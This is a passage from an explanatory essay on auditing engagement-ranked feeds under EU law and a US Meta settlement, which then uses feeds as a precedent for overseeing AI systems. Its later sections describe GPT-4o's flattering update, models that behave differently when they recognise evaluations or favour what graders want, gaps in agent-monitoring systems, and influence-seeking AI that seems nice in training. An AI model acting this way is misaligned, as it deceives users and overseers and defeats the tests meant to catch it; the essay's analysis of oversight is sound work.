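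The Commission says Meta disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night and about how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. It found Meta's time limits easy to dismiss and thought its parental controls required too much expertise and effort from parents. It relied on Meta's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information, as well as published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioral addiction. The Commission lists no experiment of its own, and this kind of evidence is better for showing that Meta overlooked a risk than for showing which feature causes the harm.

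The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The last change would be hard to verify. In Ana's example, giving a survey-based prediction a weight of −2 made the ranking score less engagement-oriented, but the sneering post still came first. Meta could likewise make a real change to its formula and leave many people's feeds much as they were.

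A proposed EU law on children's use of social media, the KIDS Act, has a similar weakness. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired that rule. But five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' 2024 workshop already used surveys about individual items, so they might satisfy such a rule without changing anything.

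Meta, like TikTok, can examine the evidence and reply in writing. It may find support in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which calls the legal basis of the July finding contestable and the decision largely strategic and symbolic. The DSA doesn't ban infinite scroll by name, so the Commission has to derive its demands from the general duty to reduce risks. According to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), TikTok had already promised to fight a similar February finding about its own addictive features, calling the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless".

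### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Under the American settlement, Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor. Bansal and Hendrix, who quote the terms, report that the auditor will have access to Meta's staff and systems, and to the raw data and internal communications needed to check whether Meta is complying. The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee. The auditor's recommendations are non-binding, but Meta must draw up a plan to correct any "material weakness". The courts can enforce the terms, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

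This is more than New Mexico got in its own court order against Meta. Swift (2026) reports for the legal news service MLex that Meta whistleblowers and others see the auditor as a key part of the deal, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect. Arturo Béjar, who had testified against Meta a week earlier, was among those who told Tech Policy Press (2026) they had real concerns about it.

Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, was harsher. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), he called the deal a form of industry self-regulation with "no real disclosure of harm". He also said he could see no monitoring of internal data, but he'd had only an hour to read the terms, and the auditor's right to raw data seems to answer that point. His criticism about harm is stronger, because the auditor checks whether Meta keeps its promises, and most of those are about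 features.

Several of the promises are easy to verify. Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and block minors after two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An auditor could confirm both without learning whether teenagers are happier or sleep better. For example, Meta would still meet the time-limit requirement if a boy reached his limit on Instagram and then watched TikTok until two in the morning.

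Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the auditor will assess compliance for five. Unless the parties extend the audits, the states will have to detect any later violations themselves.

The settlement also creates an independent research foundation, which could study questions about welfare that the auditor won't. Meta says it will "share consented user data with the foundation" for research into teenagers' well-being. Asking for consent is right, but it could distort the results. If 10% of teenagers often felt worse after using Instagram, and they were half as likely as the others to agree to share their data, they would make up only about 5% of the foundation's sample. The distortion could be larger if teenagers needed their parents' permission, because a girl hiding an eating disorder from her parents might not ask for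 it. Receiving data also wouldn't let the foundation run experiments on ranking, which require changing what teenagers see.

### Limits of inspection

The inspectors differ in who appoints them and in what they can make a company do:

| | European Commission | Yearly DSA auditor | Settlement auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | EU law | The platform | Meta and the states |
| What the inspector checks | Compliance with the DSA | Compliance with the DSA | Compliance with the settlement |
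| Power over the company | Binding decisions and fines | Recommendations the platform must answer | Recommendations, and a correction plan for material weaknesses |
| What the public gets | Press releases, then a decision without confidential parts | A report without confidential parts | Summaries |

An audit firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason not to upset its client. The DSA bans fees that depend on the result and limits how many years in a row a firm can audit the same platform, but the platform still picks the firm. The settlement is better in this respect because the states have a say in choosing the auditor, though Meta can still reject a candidate it considers too strict.

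The yearly audits don't seem to have played much part in the Commission's cases. In July it listed its evidence against Meta, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) gives a nearly identical list for the February case. Both lists include the companies' risk reports but no audits. The lists may be incomplete, but if auditors had identified the same failures, the Commission would have had strong reason to say so, since a company can't easily dismiss criticism from a firm it hired.

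JURIST reports that the settlement covers only nonprivileged material, so Meta can withhold its lawyers' confidential advice. That exception could matter a great deal because, according to the D.C. court, Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove findings about teenagers. An auditor could read every finished study and still not know which ones the lawyers had narrowed or stopped.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to treat the audit reports as confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. Parents could learn from public summaries that Meta kept its promises, but not how many teenagers felt worse after using Instagram. Independent researchers couldn't check the auditor's conclusions.

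The DSA sets a standard closer to user welfare than the settlement does, because it requires platforms to reduce risks to physical and mental well-being effectively. For rabbit holes, Isola would judge effectiveness by how often, and for how long, people get harmful runs of similar videos. That would be much better than counting removals, but it still measures what people see, and a platform could reduce those runs without anyone feeling better.

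Finding out whether people feel better requires an experiment. The Commission's rules for DSA audits allow auditors to test algorithms, but a small test would be useless, because the effects are probably small. By a standard formula, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Quitting Instagram before the 2020 election improved people's emotional state by 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small takes about 9,800 people per group. If changing one ranking signal had a quarter of that effect, detecting it would take about 157,000 people per group, or 314,000 in total.

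Unlike an outside auditor, a platform could recruit that many people. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), and Instagram got answers from almost 238,000 people in its 2021 survey of bad experiences. If TikTok agrees to stop using viewing time, the Commission could ask it to start with a random half of its users and survey people in both halves about their mood and sleep. If everyone's feed changed at once, there would be no comparison group to show whether the change had helped.

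## Whether the case is a guide to exposing other AI systems

AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm, have used feeds as an example for years. Many work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. A feed that promotes arguments because they bring in comments looks like an early and fairly mild case of that problem. If the comparison holds, the way outsiders learned about feeds could help people investigate other AI systems.

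### Feeds as a precedent

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow kind of catastrophe in *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether he decided well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we can pursue these two kinds of goal. For a while, he thinks, people will notice when a measurable proxy fails to track what they want and will replace it with a better one. Eventually the fixes will become too complicated to make without more machines that also optimize for something measurable.

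The history of recommender systems fits the early stages described in Christiano's essay, though the essay doesn't mention them. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, Instagram came to judge changes by sessions, and each new measure was still something the app could record. Christiano also warns that there may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong, because the early failures will look like ordinary corporate lobbying or poorly supervised institutions.

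That doesn't mean the later stages will follow. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this scenario is likely enough to be worth worrying about, and notes that it depends on machine learning favoring measurable goals much more than people and institutions already do. Feeds can't show whether it does, since newspapers and television stations also chased audience figures.

Stuart Russell cites recommender feeds as a warning that a machine with a badly chosen goal may change people's tastes, though so far the evidence for this comes from simulation.

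Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) that fixing feeds would be good practice for aligning more powerful AI. Feeds have billions of users who supply feedback, and hostile groups constantly try to manipulate them, so researchers would soon find out which methods work. They also made a rough estimate of the direct benefit. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on services that use recommender systems, or 100 million years every year, and that making that time 1% better would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov had "very low confidence" that the essay's final scores meant anything.

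Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the essay gave little evidence of a problem to fix. Of the four sources it cited for harm, two were news articles and one was a study of what people believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth was about phones, and email on a phone might distract people just as much as a feed. Shah wasn't convinced that feeds were harmless either, but thought that changing them without a clear problem in mind could easily make things worse.

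Vendrov and Nixon added a note, dated October 18, 2021, accepting that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative". A week later, the group of US news organizations published its reports on Haugen's documents. Those documents and later experiments show that engagement ranking promoted hostile posts, including many that readers didn't want, which answers part of Shah's objection. They haven't shown that ranking lowers people's lasting well-being, so that part of the objection still stands.

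The documents also cast doubt on Vendrov and Nixon's explanation of why companies hadn't fixed their feeds. Vendrov and Nixon said that the research was difficult and that whoever paid for it would share the benefits with everyone else. They expected companies to adopt better systems once someone showed they were practical and profitable. But Facebook already had a working fix in its "bad for the world" model, and chose a weaker version to keep the number of user sessions from falling.

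In the same discussion, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender asked how anyone would measure whether a recommender is aligned, which is still hard to answer. Another comment raised the question of what it would mean if Netflix recommended what people said they wanted and more of them then canceled their subscriptions.

### Machine failure or human choice

The main objection to using feeds as a precedent is that people made the decisions that mattered. Facebook's staff chose the weights, its researchers reported their effects, and managers kept most of the weights for years. On this view, the case is about a company that put growth first, and has little to do with machines pursuing the wrong goal.

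The objection is right about the period after Facebook's researchers documented the effect, when keeping the formula was a human decision. Before that, the software was optimizing a badly chosen proxy. Nobody at Facebook designed the software to look for posts that start fights. Staff gave comments a high weight, and the model predicted many comments for posts that made people argue. Apart from an early warning about emoji reactions, the researchers mostly documented the effect after it had happened.

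People can also discover that divisive posts do well, as BuzzFeed's writers and a Polish party's social media team did under the same incentive, without any machine learning of their own. But the software could work out what provoked each user separately, which no newspaper editor could do for billions of readers. From several hundred candidates, it could find the stranger's post most likely to provoke Ana.

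The part people played in this case may even make it a more useful precedent, because other AI companies will also choose metrics, receive warnings from their own staff and have commercial reasons to ignore those warnings. The case doesn't support the separate fear that a machine might resist correction. When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, the software ranked posts by the new formula.

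### Catching machines and catching people

Christiano gives reducing reported crimes, as opposed to preventing crime, as one example of a measurable goal. A hypothetical police district has 1,000 burglaries a year, and officers normally record 600 of them. Their chief demands a lower figure, so they talk victims out of filing reports, and the recorded total drops to 400. The table compares how an outsider might expose this with how one might expose a feed.

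| | Police district | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| The real goal | Perhaps only spoken | Written as a formula |
| Record of behavior | Partial, and officers can falsify it | Automatic logs |
| Repeating the events | Impossible | Possible with cloned accounts |
| What people experience | Similar treatment, which neighbors can compare | A different feed for each user |
| Who knows about it | The officers who do it | Possibly nobody |
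| Signs of harm | Individual victims who know what happened | Small differences between large groups |
| The second measure | A government survey of households | Mostly the company's own surveys |

On the first three rows, the feed is easier to investigate. Researchers can rerun a feed with cloned accounts, but they can't rerun an officer's week. However, reading the weights doesn't explain why a model expects a particular post to draw comments, and once a company replaces a system, outsiders can't test the old one.

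The differences in the other rows explain why exposing feeds took so long. An officer who turned a victim away knows it and could confess to a reporter. A ranking engineer may sincerely believe that more comments mean happier users, so there may be no wrongdoing for anyone to confess. Most of Haugen's documents show staff discovering a problem rather than planning one. The victim also knows that an officer turned her away, while a teenager can't know how she would have felt with a different feed.

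The last row probably matters most. A household survey would still find about 1,000 burglaries, and anyone could compare that with the 400 on record. Outside researchers have built similar checks on feeds, such as asking Twitter users whether they wanted to see each tweet, but these checks cover only hundreds or thousands of the company's hundreds of millions of users.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

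In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause was similar to the problem with engagement ranking. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, these are scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. That signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

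Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. In this invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval is added to the main signal with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.68. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.04 to 0.98. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

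OpenAI's tests before launch missed the model's flattery. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat (2025), users widely reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Facebook, by contrast, took about two years to drop downstream MSI for political and health posts, and about three to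 stop counting angry reactions.

One reason for the difference is that a single conversation was enough to reveal the problem. Someone who described a foolish plan and got extravagant praise could recognize the flattery and post a screenshot. Ana can't do this with her feed, because she doesn't see the posts that ranked lower. Because ChatGPT's users were all using the same model, they could also compare its responses, and they remembered how it had behaved the week before. With more than 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, many noticed the problem at the same time.

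The update also clearly failed OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and has a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted. The problem was easy to fix too, because the previous version was still available.

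OpenAI then promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. By contrast, according to Stepanov's notes, Facebook wouldn't launch a safer ranking if it reduced MSI too much. But OpenAI made its promise only after overruling its own testers, and outsiders still depend on its account of the cause. A hacker claimed to have extracted the model's standing instructions from before and after the change. Those instructions might explain some of the flattery, but he couldn't see the reward signals.

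The quick discovery may also make such failures seem easier to notice than they are. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. If an update raised the share of flattering answers from 10% to 12%, no user would notice from their own conversations. A researcher would need about 3,800 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. An outsider could do this if they thought to look for flattery and could still use the old version. Finding out whether flattered users make worse decisions would be much harder, as it is with feeds.

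### Systems that can hide

The most important difference between feeds and the systems that worry Christiano most is that feeds don't try to hide anything. A feed's formula works the same way whether or not a researcher is watching, and people were responsible wherever evidence about feeds was hidden.

The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that try to gain influence. Such a system would have a reason to perform well in training, because that would get it trusted and widely used. Testing whether it seems nice could then reward it for seeming nice. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce systems like this.

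Current models already show some of the necessary abilities. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. It also found that as training progresses, models can increasingly favor what they think a grader wants over what the user asked for. The systems meant to catch misbehavior also have gaps. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

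An AI system that can tell when it is being tested could seriously undermine the equivalent of a sock-puppet audit. Suppose an AI agent breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

AI companies also use some models only internally, so outsiders can't open test accounts and the public can't post screenshots. A feed has little effect until people use it, but an internal model could write code or help train its successor without any outside users.

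More capable systems are easier to investigate in at least one way, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators can read that reasoning, whereas a ranking score comes with no explanation. This helps only if the written reasoning reveals what led to the action. Apollo plans to test whether such reasoning would expose a model that was working against its developers.

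### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

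METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the assessment. They know what kind of evidence is missing because METR kept the right to describe the gaps, whereas the academics who used Facebook's dataset of shared links were not warned that it was incomplete.

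OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full findings.

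Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar them from publishing what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In early December, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal, 2026).

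Another limit is that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees message each other. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed this out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Much of what the public knows about Facebook's ranking came from Workplace, Facebook's equivalent of Slack. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

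The evaluators at OpenAI are mainly looking for models that deceive people, cheat in training or evade control. That is a sensible priority given what such models could do. None of the announced assessments will measure whether people are better off because they use ChatGPT. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but outsiders have no comparable data to check whether it has.
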